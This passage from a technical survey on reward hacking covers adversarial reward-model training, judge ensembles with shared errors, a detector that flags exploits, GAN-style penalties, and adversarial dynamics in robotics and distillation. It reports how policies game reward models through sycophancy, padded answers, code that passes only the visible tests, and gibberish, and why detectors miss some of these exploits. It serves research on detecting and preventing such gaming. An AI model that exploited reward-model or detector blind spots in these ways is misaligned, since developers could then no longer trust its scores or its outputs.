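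Each round has only about 1,000 pairs, so a developer could have people check all of them, or at least a random sample. The search would then find the hard cases and people would provide the true labels, much as in the 2016 proposal.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) finds adversarial examples without using a policy to search for them. It generates variants of answers that people have already compared, and keeps those that reverse the reward model's ranking. Each variant inherits the label of its original, on the assumption that the rewriting has not changed the answer's quality. The paper generates the variants automatically to avoid labelling costs, and notes that people could check them.

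*CoRe*, the video method from the section on refitting, assumes that its generator's current videos are worse than a preferred real video for the same prompt. The reward model takes about ten training steps on fresh samples for every generator step. This lets it keep up with a generator that changes quickly, but the assumption becomes less accurate as the generator improves. The loss therefore also compares preferred real videos with poor ones, because those labels stay correct as the generator changes.

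### What the retrained reward models achieved

Bukharin and colleagues repeated the search against each new reward model and stopped after two rounds, when it no longer succeeded. This result applies only to their search method, which covers only readable text and relies on a second model to flag bad responses. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched outside readable text and got a top-ranked reward model to score meaningless text above good answers in at least 97% of cases.

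The main benefit was stability. Policies trained on real preference data kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the simulated setting, the best gold score rose only slightly, so the method mostly postpones the decline. That still matters to a developer who can't measure the true score and so doesn't know when to stop training.

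Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, with 83.99 on RewardBench against 83.29 for conventional training. It also hardly changed in the clinical counselling study described earlier, where retraining did not stop the exploitation, so a standard accuracy test evidently can't show whether a repair has worked.

Training the reward model with about 1,000 adversarial examples gave the best policies, and using more made them worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the examples resemble one another, so the reward model overfits to them.

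The whole procedure took 672 hours of computing on A100 processors, compared with 224 for conventional RLHF. Training a reward model takes 32 hours and training a policy takes 192. Each adversarial round trains one of each, so it uses as much computing as a full conventional run.

### Errors that every reward model shares

The main limitation, which Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, is that the search misses any answer that all the reward models overrate. Amodei and colleagues had similarly warned about combining several reward functions, because some bad behaviour may affect all of them together.

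Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make this precise. Suppose J judges score an answer, and judge j's error is c + u_j, where c is common to all of them and u_j is its own. If these parts are independent, then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

The shared error c appears only in the first line, and disagreement does not depend on it. Adding judges shrinks the second term of that line but never the first. Afrin and Shihab also prove that nothing computed from the judges' scores alone can reveal c. If both reward models score B at 3.0, the scores fit a true reward of 3.0 with no error and a true reward of −5 with a shared error of 8 equally well. Only evidence from outside the panel can distinguish these cases.

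The size of the shared error depends on the reward models. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. If the errors of additional models were equally correlated, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 1.8. These estimates may be too pessimistic, because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another learned model, and noise in that model looks like an error shared by all the reward models.

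Combining judges still helped. When choosing the best of 32 answers to each of 120 math test problems, panels of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement did no better than a plain average. Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement among language reward models was only weakly related to their error. This agrees with the −0.05 on ordinary answers.

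### Training on damaged text

A developer can avoid relying on a second reward model by making a text worse on purpose. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, do this for reward models and for two kinds of search-engine model, which also give texts a score. They misspell words, swap them, or insert an unrelated sentence, and add a penalty to the training loss:

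w · max(0, R(damaged text) − R(original text))²

The penalty is zero unless the damage raises the score, and w sets the strength of the training. The label is again an assumption, but a modest one, since it requires only that damage does not improve a text. Another technique, projected gradient descent, shifts the numbers that represent words inside the model in the direction that increases the model's loss.

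Training against one kind of damage often gave little protection against another, so they combined four methods. They then tested a reward model of three billion parameters by editing rejected answers, in up to 512 steps, until they outscored the preferred ones. The table shows how often the edits succeeded:

| Kind of edit | Ordinary training | Combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to letters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
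| Replacements chosen with the model's gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible replacements from a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |

The combined training included the first two kinds of edit but not the third. Its main effect against the third was to raise the average number of steps required from 49 to 83. An inserted sentence raised the score of a preferred answer in 2.33% of cases before combined training and 0.03% after.

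Tamber and colleagues also trained eight-billion-parameter policies against reward models of the same size. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, preferred the policies trained against the adversarially trained reward models. At medium strength, these policies won about 46% of comparisons and lost 40% to 43%, with the rest tied. The margin is small but statistically significant, and these policies stayed closer to their starting point.

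Raising the strength of adversarial training from medium to high, at least a doubling, made no significant difference to the policies. The medium version did slightly better at one setting of the divergence penalty, and the high version did slightly better at the other. The test could have missed a small effect, but it gives no reason to go above medium strength. The high-strength reward model predicted held-out preferences less accurately than the ordinary reward model, but it produced better policies.

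### A detector inside the reward model

All these methods correct the reward model's score. But the model computes thousands of internal values before it reduces them to one number, and those values may differ between answers that get the same score. Wang and colleagues describe this compression as a basic cause of reward hacking, since a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a detector, the Auditor, on the values in the reward model's last layer before the score. The Auditor outputs A, the estimated probability that an answer is genuinely good. A policy called the Hacker earns the reward model's score plus a term proportional to log A, so it is trained to find answers that score highly and escape detection. The reward model stays frozen.

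The Auditor's good examples are answers that people preferred, checked against a true measure of the task. The bad examples come from the Hacker, whose answers are not all exploits, so a filter scores each one by

S = (1 − alignment) · excess

The excess is how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, as a multiple of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's answer 4, the excess is 2. The alignment compares directions inside the reward model. It is 1 if the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does, and 0 if the directions are unrelated. With an excess of 2, S is 1.8 when the alignment is 0.1 and 0.2 when it is 0.9. The filter therefore selects answers that gain a lot of reward in an unusual way.

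This label is also assumed, and Beigi and colleagues compared it with a true one. When they selected the bad examples by the true measure of the task instead, the final policies exploited the reward model about as much as they did with the assumed label. With no filter, the policies exploited it more, especially in programming.

Two measures keep the contest balanced. After a warm-up, the Auditor trains only while the Hacker is fooling it, and a store of 1,000 earlier exploits stops it from forgetting old ones. The trained Auditor is then frozen, and the policy that people will use trains on the reward

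R(x,y) · A^γ

with γ set to 2 or 3. Among answers with similarly high scores, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average A of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. At γ = 2, those values would leave 79% of the reward for the first and 4% for the second. (The rule presupposes positive scores, because shrinking a negative one would raise it.)

Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of exploitation: sycophancy, where the model drops a correct answer because the user disagrees; needless length; and programs that pass the visible tests without solving the problem. They included Adv-RM as a baseline, which is the closest thing to an independent replication of it. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were typical of the three models they used:

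| Training | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Gaming the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's finds | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Adv-RM reduced exploitation in all nine combinations of model and task. This is useful confirmation from a group with no stake in its success, although the group did not repeat the measurement of how long training stays stable. Adv-RM also reduced helpfulness in the sycophancy test from 79.2 to 72.8, compared with 78.6 under the Auditor.

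Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to exploits that resemble ordinary answers, on which two reward models trained on the same data agree. This is the shared error that Afrin and Shihab describe. Retraining the reward model on the exploits the Hacker found also beat Adv-RM on every measure of exploitation, so better training examples explain part of the Auditor's advantage over Adv-RM.

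They credit the rest to the Auditor's monitoring throughout training, and argue that a policy can eventually get around a retrained reward model. But the Auditor is also frozen at that stage, so a policy could in principle get around it too. The Auditor's advantage more likely comes from having already trained against a Hacker that was adapting to it.

The Auditor is also far from perfect as a detector, with an average AUC of 0.82. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen genuine answer gets a higher A than a randomly chosen exploit, so guessing gives 0.5. Beigi and colleagues also report error rates of 4% to 9%, which would imply an AUC of at least 0.85, so the two results must come from different sets of answers.

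Detection transferred well between sycophancy and length (AUC 0.75 to 0.77), but AUC reached only 0.55 to 0.62 when either training or testing involved programming. Tamber and colleagues likewise found that protection against one kind of manipulation did not reliably extend to others. A developer therefore needs some idea of which exploits to expect, even with an automatic search.

*HARVE* (2026) offers more evidence that the internal values contain the missing information. Many reward models compute the score as w · h, where h is the list of internal values and w a list of weights. *HARVE* compares good answers with matched exploits to find the directions in h associated with exploitation, and then removes those directions from w. For a single direction v of length 1, the new weights are

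w′ = w − (w · v) v

so moving along v no longer changes the score. This requires no training, and on eight reward models it made the scores more robust than fine-tuning did while preserving their general accuracy.

Both methods need access to the reward model's internals, so they cannot be used on models offered only as a service. Beigi and colleagues add that the Auditor may miss exploits that resemble what people preferred, and flaws that come from the preference data. If raters consistently favoured confident but wrong answers, the Auditor would learn to treat them as genuine unless the true measure of the task excluded them.

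## The link to generative adversarial networks

The Hacker and the Auditor in the previous section train in much the same way as the two networks in a generative adversarial network, or GAN. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced GANs to generate realistic samples such as images. Its theory is useful here because it gives an exact formula for what a network learns when it trains only on membership labels. It also exposes a conflict, because a GAN succeeds when its samples match the data, while a policy should usually do better than its data.

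### The generator and the discriminator

A GAN's generator, G, turns random noise z into a sample. Its discriminator, D, receives a mixture of real and generated samples and outputs the probability that each one is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks train on the same quantity, which D tries to raise and G tries to lower:

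min over G of [ max over D of ( E_data[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))] ) ]

Let p_data(x) be how often x occurs in the data and p_gen(x) how often the generator produces it. The part of the objective that depends on D(x) is p_data · log D + p_gen · log(1 − D). Setting its derivative to zero gives the best discriminator for a fixed generator:

D\*(x) = p_data(x) / ( p_data(x) + p_gen(x) )

If a sample makes up 10% of the data and 30% of the generator's output, D\* is 0.25. With this discriminator, the objective equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions are identical. The generator therefore minimizes the objective by matching the data distribution exactly, and D\* then outputs one half for every sample.

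Early in training, the generator's samples are poor and D gives them a low probability of being real, so minimizing log(1 − D) gives the generator almost no gradient to learn from. If that probability is 0.01, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to D's raw score is only 0.01 in size, while the slope of log D is 0.99. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommend training the generator to raise log D, which has the same equilibrium but a much stronger gradient at the start.

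### The discriminator as a penalty

The terms translate directly to the problem of this report:

| In a GAN | In policy training |
|---|---|
| Real samples | Recorded states and actions |
| Generator | Policy |
| Generated samples | Visited states and actions |
| Discriminator | Novelty estimator that refits on visited states |
| −log D | Penalty |

With the best discriminator, the penalty is

u(s,a) = −log D\*(s,a) = log( 1 + p_policy(s,a) / p_data(s,a) )

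The penalty is 0.69 for an action that the policy takes exactly as often as it appears in the data, 2.4 for one that the policy takes ten times as often, and infinite for one that is missing from the data. It grows logarithmically with the ratio of the two frequencies, while CQL's penalty grows in proportion to a similar ratio.

Each discriminator update is a form of refitting that labels visited states as unknown and keeps the dataset's states in training as known. Like COMBO's penalty, it catches B even if an ensemble's members agree about B, but it would also catch C.

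*Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) explains how membership labels affect a learner by recasting a GAN as a reinforcement learning problem. The agent, or actor, chooses every pixel of an image. The environment then shows either the actor's image or a real one, with equal probability, and gives a reward of 1 if the image is real. The critic, which learns to predict this reward from the image, is the discriminator, and the actor, which is trained to raise the critic's prediction, is the generator.

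The coin alone determines the reward, so the actor cannot change the average reward. The critic cannot learn this from examples, which show only that certain features occur with reward. When the actor adds those features to its images, they stop predicting reward, and the critic lowers its estimates. Pfau and Vinyals trace the adversarial behaviour of GANs to this. In ordinary actor-critic training, actions do affect the reward, so the two networks have compatible objectives.

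The same holds for a penalty learned from membership labels. A policy can lower the penalty by choosing actions that look more like the data, whether or not this leads to better outcomes. A measured outcome is different because the policy's action helped cause it.

### Imitation, where matching is the goal

The GAN framework suits imitation well. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), a policy learns from recordings of an expert, with no reward and no chance to ask the expert questions. The method, GAIL, compares policies by their occupancy measure ρ, which is how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting less. Only one policy has any given occupancy measure, so a policy that matches the expert's must act as the expert does. GAIL minimises

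JSD(ρ_π, ρ_expert) − λ · H(π)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence and H(π) is the entropy, or variety, of the policy's actions. In each round, GAIL runs the policy, trains the discriminator to separate its steps from the expert's, and updates the policy by reinforcement learning with the discriminator's output as the reward.

An image generator can adjust its pixels by following the discriminator's gradient, but a policy cannot adjust its states this way because they come from an environment that it has no gradient for. The policy can instead use the discriminator's output as a reward. This penalizes actions that lead to unfamiliar states several steps later, so the policy learns to avoid drifting from the expert's path. DAgger addresses the same drift by collecting more labels from the expert.

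Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. It almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, a humanoid body, it matched the expert with every dataset size, while supervised copying never got above 60%. Copying did better on a simple reaching task, where it needed fewer recordings. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the environment as the expert had when learning from the true reward, so a team with only a dataset can't use it.

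Membership labels work in this setting because an expert produced the data. "Came from the dataset" is then a reasonable stand-in for "good".

### A policy that should beat its data

Most offline datasets mix good and bad behaviour. Suppose the data for some state are split evenly between an action worth 1 and standing still, which is worth 0. The ideal policy always takes the first action. Under this policy, the discriminator outputs 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third, for that action, so the penalty is 1.1. The penalty for standing still, which the policy never does, is 0. The penalty therefore pushes the policy back towards standing still, although the data contain plenty of evidence that the other action is better.

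If the policy copies the data instead, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. The penalty is then 0.69 for both actions, so it does not affect the choice between them.

*Dual Generator Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Vuong, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analyses a single policy that has to both fool the discriminator and maximise value. By the paper's formula, the policy in this example would take the good action about 85% of the time and stand still otherwise. That is worse than the ideal policy, and the discriminator can still distinguish it from the data.

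The DASCO method adds a second, auxiliary generator trained only to fool the discriminator. The discriminator receives an equal mixture of actions from the policy and the auxiliary generator. The policy can now always take the good action while the auxiliary generator always stands still. Their mixture matches the data, so D is one half everywhere and the policy is not penalized for leaving out the bad half.

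#### How far the policy can move

If the mixture matches the data exactly, then p_aux = 2 · p_data − p_policy. A probability cannot be negative, so the policy can take an action at most twice as often as it appears in the data. Vuong and colleagues describe the policy as optimising within the support of the data, meaning anywhere the data have some coverage, but the factor of two is much stricter. If expert actions make up 1% of the dataset, the policy can choose them at most 2% of the time. The factor comes from the equal mixture, so if the policy supplied only a tenth of the samples, it could take an action up to ten times as often as it appears in the data.

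The limit can also fail in the other direction, because the combined objective does not force an exact match. In the earlier example with A at 90% of the data and B at 10%, the limit would keep the policy's share of B to 20%. Raising that share to 100% would add 1.6 to the estimated reward, while the discriminator's part of the objective would subtract only about 0.2. That part can never subtract more than log 4, or about 1.4, so a large enough overestimate always outweighs it.

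As another safeguard, DASCO multiplies the estimated value of an action by D(s,a)/D(s,a_data) when it updates the policy, where a_data is the recorded action. The value then counts for less if the discriminator rates the action as unlikely. DASCO scored 64.4 and 74.1 on two large AntMaze datasets with this weighting, and zero on both without it. Removing the second generator lowered scores by less, from 63.9 to 55.0 and from 54.3 to 45.1 on two other large-maze datasets. The weighting may therefore contribute more than the second generator that gives the method its name, although the two tests used different datasets.

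On the six standard AntMaze datasets, DASCO scored a total of 506.1, against 431.3 for IQL and 414.0 for CQL. On four new datasets with noisy or systematically biased actions, DASCO totalled 294.7, IQL 172.3 and CQL 234.4. At least on the new datasets, Vuong and colleagues selected the policies for all three methods by testing them in the real environment, so a team without that access should expect lower scores. *DiffPoGAN* (2024) argues that the mixture of two generators may have long tails and several peaks, which could trap the policy in mediocre behaviour, and that a second generator adds complexity and uncertainty.

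### Success classifiers in robotics

Robotics provides a clear example of a policy that fools a fixed classifier. People can easily tell from a photograph whether a book is on a shelf, but it is hard to write a formula that does the same. An engineer can instead train a classifier on photographs of success and failure, and reward the robot with log p(success | s), the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that state s is a success. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, explain that the policy can then reach states that are unlike any in the training photographs and that the classifier wrongly scores as successes. In their view, a fixed classifier would prevent this only if its training failures covered the whole state space.

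*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) presents VICE, a method in which the user supplies only examples of success and the failures come from the policy. Each round runs the policy, trains the classifier to separate the examples from the states the policy visited, and updates the policy. Every visited state therefore counts as a failure. If the policy finds an image that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, that image enters the next round's training data with a negative label, and the policy stops getting rewarded for it.

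Fu and colleagues give the discriminator a special form:

D(s,a) = p(s,a) / ( p(s,a) + π(a|s) )

Here p is the learned success model, which supplies the reward, and π is the policy's known probability of taking the action. When the discriminator's output D is one half everywhere, p equals π, and the success model still scores actions differently although D does not. This partly answers the objection that a discriminator becomes useless at equilibrium.

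The method also lets the user specify whether success should happen at every step, at a particular time or at least once. This prevents a different kind of exploit, in which a vacuum cleaner that earns reward for picking up dirt keeps dumping the dirt and collecting it again. If the objective is the probability of at least one success, two attempts with a 50% chance each are worth 0.75, and further repetitions add less and less.

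VICE's classifier later supplied the reward in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which describes a system for training robots with little human engineering.

### When real successes count as failures

Labelling every visited state as a failure works well while the policy mostly fails. As it improves, more of those labels become false.

Suppose a robot has to push a mug onto a coaster. The classifier trains on 100 photographs of success, labelled "success", and 100 images of where the policy left the mug, all labelled "failure". If the policy succeeds half the time and its successes look like the examples, 150 of the training images show a mug on a coaster, and 100 of those are labelled "success". The classifier's best output for such an image is therefore 100/150, or 0.67. When the policy succeeds every time, the best output falls to 0.5.

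Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, propose a remedy that treats the policy's states as unlabelled instead of as failures. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) gives the loss for a reward model R as

η · E_success[−log R] + E_unlabelled[−log(1 − R)] − η · E_success[−log(1 − R)]

where η is the share of successes. The middle term treats all the unlabelled states as failures. The last term subtracts the part of that loss that comes from successes, using the examples as stand-ins for them. If p_success and p_unlabelled are how often an image occurs in each set, the best output is η · p_success / p_unlabelled, up to a maximum of 1.

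In the mug example with η = 0.5, images of success have a weight of 0.5 towards "success" and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 towards "failure", so the output is 1. The next table gives the output for a successful image at several success rates:

| Policy's true success rate | Every visited state a failure | Unlabelled, η fixed at 0.5 | Unlabelled, η correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
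| 90% | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The correction requires knowing η, which changes as the policy learns. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* fixes it at 0.5, which is easier to justify for a fixed dataset than for a policy whose success rate may rise from 0 to 100%. If η is set too low, the correction removes only part of the false labels' effect. If it is set too high, as in the table's first row, the weight towards "failure" becomes negative. The loss then falls without limit as the output approaches 1, so training needs an extra safeguard.

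The mug example so far is also fairly harmless, because actual failures score 0 in every row and the ranking stays correct. It can go wrong when there is more than one way to succeed. Suppose 90 of the 100 examples show the mug at the centre of the coaster and 10 show it near the edge. Both are acceptable. The policy leaves the mug at the centre 10 times, near the edge 50 times and off the coaster 40 times. The ordinary classifier scores the centre at 90/(90 + 10) = 0.9 and the edge at 10/(10 + 50) = 0.17, so it heavily penalises an acceptable result.

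Treating the policy's images as unlabelled does not help here. Even with the correct η of 0.6, the edge scores 0.6 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.12, slightly less than before. The correction assumes that the policy's successes have the same mix as the examples. It also treats anything the classifier cannot distinguish from an example as a success, including failures that look like successes.

### Asking about the highest score

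A person can settle such cases by looking at the image. Singh and colleagues add this human check to VICE in a method called VICE-RAQ, where RAQ stands for reinforcement learning with active queries. At fixed intervals, the robot picks one of the states it has visited since the last query, shows the image to a user and asks whether it is a success. The method then adds the answer to the classifier's training data as a true label.

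The robot asks about the state with the highest estimated probability of success. Singh and colleagues found that the more usual choice, the state where the classifier is least certain, did not produce very good results. They argue that the classifier does not have to be accurate everywhere as long as it avoids false positives, which attract the policy and occur only in states with high scores.

This avoids the circularity described earlier, where an agent that asks only about uncertain states never asks about B. In the toy example, B has the highest estimated reward, so the agent would query B first and learn its true value of −5. The rule is less suited to finding false negatives. It would skip the mug near the edge, which scores 0.17, as long as the robot had also left a mug at the centre since the last query.

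In each run on a real robot, the user answered queries about only 25 to 75 of the tens of thousands of states that the robot visited. The robot learned from camera images to push mugs onto a coaster, place books on a shelf and drape cloth over an object, each within one to four hours of practice. Singh and colleagues note that VICE on its own typically needed around 50,000 example images and millions of steps of practice for this kind of task.

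### Discriminators for language models

A language model can also train against a discriminator that changes along with it. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, use this method for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Their teacher, GPT-5-Chat, is available only as a service, so the researchers get its answers but not the probabilities behind them. The usual approach is to train the student to copy the answers word by word.

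Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), makes the student the generator. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output for a score, D. For each prompt, it compares the teacher's answer with the student's and trains on the usual loss for reward models, with the teacher's answer always marked as better. The student then trains by reinforcement learning with D as its reward. Before this adversarial training, the student is trained to copy the teacher's answers, while the discriminator is trained to tell the teacher's answers from the student's.

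#### Frozen against co-trained

Ye, Dong and colleagues also tested a frozen discriminator. They warmed up the student, trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes through the data, then froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while the teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens on the test prompts. They saw no sign of exploitation throughout training with the co-trained discriminator.

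This is one of the most direct comparisons of frozen and refitted rewards in the literature, and it favours refitting. But the students trained with GAD also wrote answers that were 11% to 36% longer than before on the main test set, depending on the model. Ye, Dong and colleagues chose which version of each student to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length, so the reported results would not show whether answers grew too long late in training.

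Students trained with GAD beat those that had only copied the teacher on all four test sets. On the main test set, the largest GAD student, with 14 billion parameters, scored 52.1, compared with 50.6 for the same-sized student that had only copied and 51.7 for the teacher. GPT-4o scored the answers, but human annotators mostly preferred the GAD answers too. Using a stronger discriminator, with seven billion parameters, lowered the score of a student with three billion from 48.9 to 47.8. Without the discriminator's warm-up, a student with seven billion parameters did no better than one that had only copied the teacher.

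The method suits distillation for the same reason GAIL suits imitation. The teacher's answers are usually better than the student's, so a label that records only which of them wrote an answer is a good indication of its quality.

#### Old answers as negatives

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, work out what GAD's discriminator learns. If τ(y) is the teacher's probability of giving answer y, and q(y) is the probability of y among the student answers that the discriminator trains on, the best score is

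log( τ(y) / q(y) ) + a constant for each prompt

The reward for an answer therefore depends on how often the student has been giving it. Suppose the teacher gives one kind of answer 80% of the time and another 20%, while the current student does the reverse. The reward for the first kind is then 2.77 higher than for the second. The next update changes how often the student gives each kind, so the rewards change too.

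Ma and colleagues make the reward steadier by drawing half of the discriminator's student answers from a pool of recent ones. If earlier students gave the two kinds equally often, the gap shrinks from 2.77 to 2.01. The student still trains only on its newest answers. Across two students, three judge models and four test sets, the method scored higher than GAD in all 24 comparisons, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 points. The comparisons share prompts and reference answers, so they are much weaker evidence than 24 independent tests would be.

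Their results also partially replicate GAD, which again did better than copying on average, though the margin ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points depending on the student and the judge.

Pfau and Vinyals tried a similar pool of old samples for GANs ten years earlier and could not get correct samples even for simple distributions. The formula suggests this happened because old answers in the pool make q differ from the student's current distribution. A student that matched the teacher exactly would then still earn extra reward for answers that earlier students rarely gave. This matters much less when the goal is better answers than when it is to reproduce a distribution.

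In practice, the students were far from the equilibrium. In the one run that Ma and colleagues describe in detail, GAD's discriminator identified the teacher's answer in 89% of fresh pairs on average. At equilibrium the rate would be 50%, which would leave the student without guidance.

#### Distillation without a discriminator

The adversarial game may not be necessary. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, collect one answer per prompt from the student before any training and pair it with the teacher's. After a warm-up, they train the student directly on these fixed pairs to make the teacher's answers more likely and its own original answers less likely. SODA matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, by 0.9 points on average, and took about 4 hours instead of 40.

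This is compatible with the result with the frozen discriminator, even though SODA's comparisons are frozen too, because SODA has no separate scorer. The student never generates new answers in search of a high score, so it has much less opportunity to exploit a scorer's mistakes.

SODA even got worse when Chen, Wang and colleagues replaced the original answers with new ones from the partly trained student. Scores on the main test set fell from about 49 to between 47.4 and 48.5, and the drop was larger the later they made the replacement. They attribute this to the student's improvement, which meant that its answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's. This is a form of the false-negative problem from robotics. They expect it to also limit SODA for students with 72 billion parameters or more, whose answers may already be comparable to the teacher's before training begins.

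## Arms races between policy and penalty, and training instability

When a policy and its penalty both keep training, the process can go one of four ways. It can settle, so that further training changes neither. It can cycle, with the policy dropping a behaviour when the penalty on it rises and returning to it when the penalty falls. It can collapse into total pessimism, where the penalty makes every action look bad and the policy learns nothing useful. Or each repair to the penalty can work, but the policy then finds a new blind spot.

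### A game between two numbers

Cycling needs neither neural networks nor false labels. Let x be how strongly a policy favours an untested action over its usual one, with negative values for avoiding it. Let y be the score of the untested action relative to the usual one. The payoff is x times y, which the policy tries to raise and the penalty player tries to lower. If each follows its own gradient with a step of 0.1, the updates are

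x ← x + 0.1 · y

y ← y − 0.1 · x

The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither player gains by moving alone. Suppose they start at x = 1 and y = 0. The policy favours the action, so the penalty player lowers the action's score. Once the score is negative, the policy shifts away from the action until it avoids it. The penalty player then gains by raising the score again, and the policy shifts back towards the action.

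If both players update at the same time, the squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², grows by a factor of 1.01 per step. After 100 steps, the distance has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. A smaller step slows this growth but doesn't stop it. If the players take turns, so that the penalty player responds to the policy's new x, the quantity x² + y² + 0.1xy stays constant. The pair circles the equilibrium about once every 63 steps without converging to it.

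Now charge the penalty player a quadratic cost of ½c·y² for extreme scores. Its update becomes y ← y − 0.1 · (x + c·y), and the game converges even with simultaneous steps:

| Updates | Cost c | Distance after 100 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0 | 1.64 |
| Alternating | 0 | Within 3% of 1 |
| Simultaneous | 1 | 0.008 |
| Simultaneous | 2 | 0.0004 |
| Simultaneous | 10 | 0.37 |

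A cost of 10 works badly because the penalty player barely reacts, so the policy has little reason to move.

In the methods from earlier sections, this cost comes from the recorded data. It is small far from the data, which is consistent with RAMBO's values diverging when λ was large.

### The same circle in adversarial networks

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduce a GAN to almost the same game. Every real sample is the number 0, the generator always outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator scores a sample x as ψ·x. Near the equilibrium at θ = ψ = 0, the payoff is roughly a constant plus ½·ψθ. Mescheder and colleagues prove that simultaneous updates move away from this equilibrium at any step size. In their simulations, alternating updates circled it in stable cycles.

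The discriminator's slope ψ is steepest just as the generator reaches the real data, so it pushes the generator out on the other side. Nothing in the ordinary loss flattens the slope once the samples match. A gradient penalty does, by adding this term to the discriminator's loss:

(γ/2) · E_data[ ‖∇D(x)‖² ]

In the small example, the term equals (γ/2)·ψ², as in the two-number game. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) likewise explains that when generated and real samples coincide, a discriminator with zero slope provides no gradient to move the generated samples away.

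Mescheder and colleagues prove that, for GANs in general, training with this penalty converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium, the steps are small, and the generator can reproduce the data exactly. They also trained a generator on photographs from 1,000 categories. Training was stable with the penalty, but without it the generator soon produced only a few kinds of image.

The theorem's condition about reproducing the data suits imitation. If the policy is meant to outperform its data, the theorem does not guarantee that training it against a discriminator will converge.

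### Failure in linear-quadratic control

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains an agent alongside an adversary that disturbs it, for example by pushing on a robot's joints. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and reported that it made training more stable on simulated tasks such as walking and hopping. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) found that the method can fail even in linear-quadratic control, one of the simplest and best-understood settings in engineering. In this setting, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the agent's and adversary's actions, and the objective is quadratic.

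One of their examples has a single state x, a control u chosen by the agent and a disturbance w chosen by the adversary:

next x = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w

cost per step = x² + u² − 2.07w²

The agent tries to lower the total cost and the adversary tries to raise it. The last term penalizes the adversary by 2.07 per unit of w². With no control, the state grows 2.7-fold every step. The agent uses the rule u = kx, where k is about 5.5 at equilibrium.

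Suppose the agent starts at k = 4.6, where the state shrinks by 37% per step without disturbances. A steady push of w = 1 holds the state about 0.41 away from zero. The agent's cost is then 3.64 per step, while the adversary's penalty is only 2.07. Doubling the push quadruples the adversary's net gain, so the adversary has no best response because a larger push is always better. When Zhang and colleagues trained the adversary from this start, it went straight to disturbances that made the system unstable. At k = 5.5, the same push gives the agent a cost of only 1.17 per step, which is less than the adversary's penalty, so the adversary would lose by making it.

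Training can also fail from a safer starting point, k = 6.6, where the adversary does have a best response, w = 2.56x. Zhang and colleagues trained the adversary until it reached that response, then held it fixed while they trained the agent. The adversary's own cost is then 13.6x² per step, which is subtracted from the agent's cost of (1 + k²)x². Once k drops below about 3.55, the difference is negative, so the agent can lower its total cost by letting the state grow. Gradient steps move k towards 2.92, where the state stops shrinking. The agent exploits the fixed adversary much as a policy exploits a fixed penalty.

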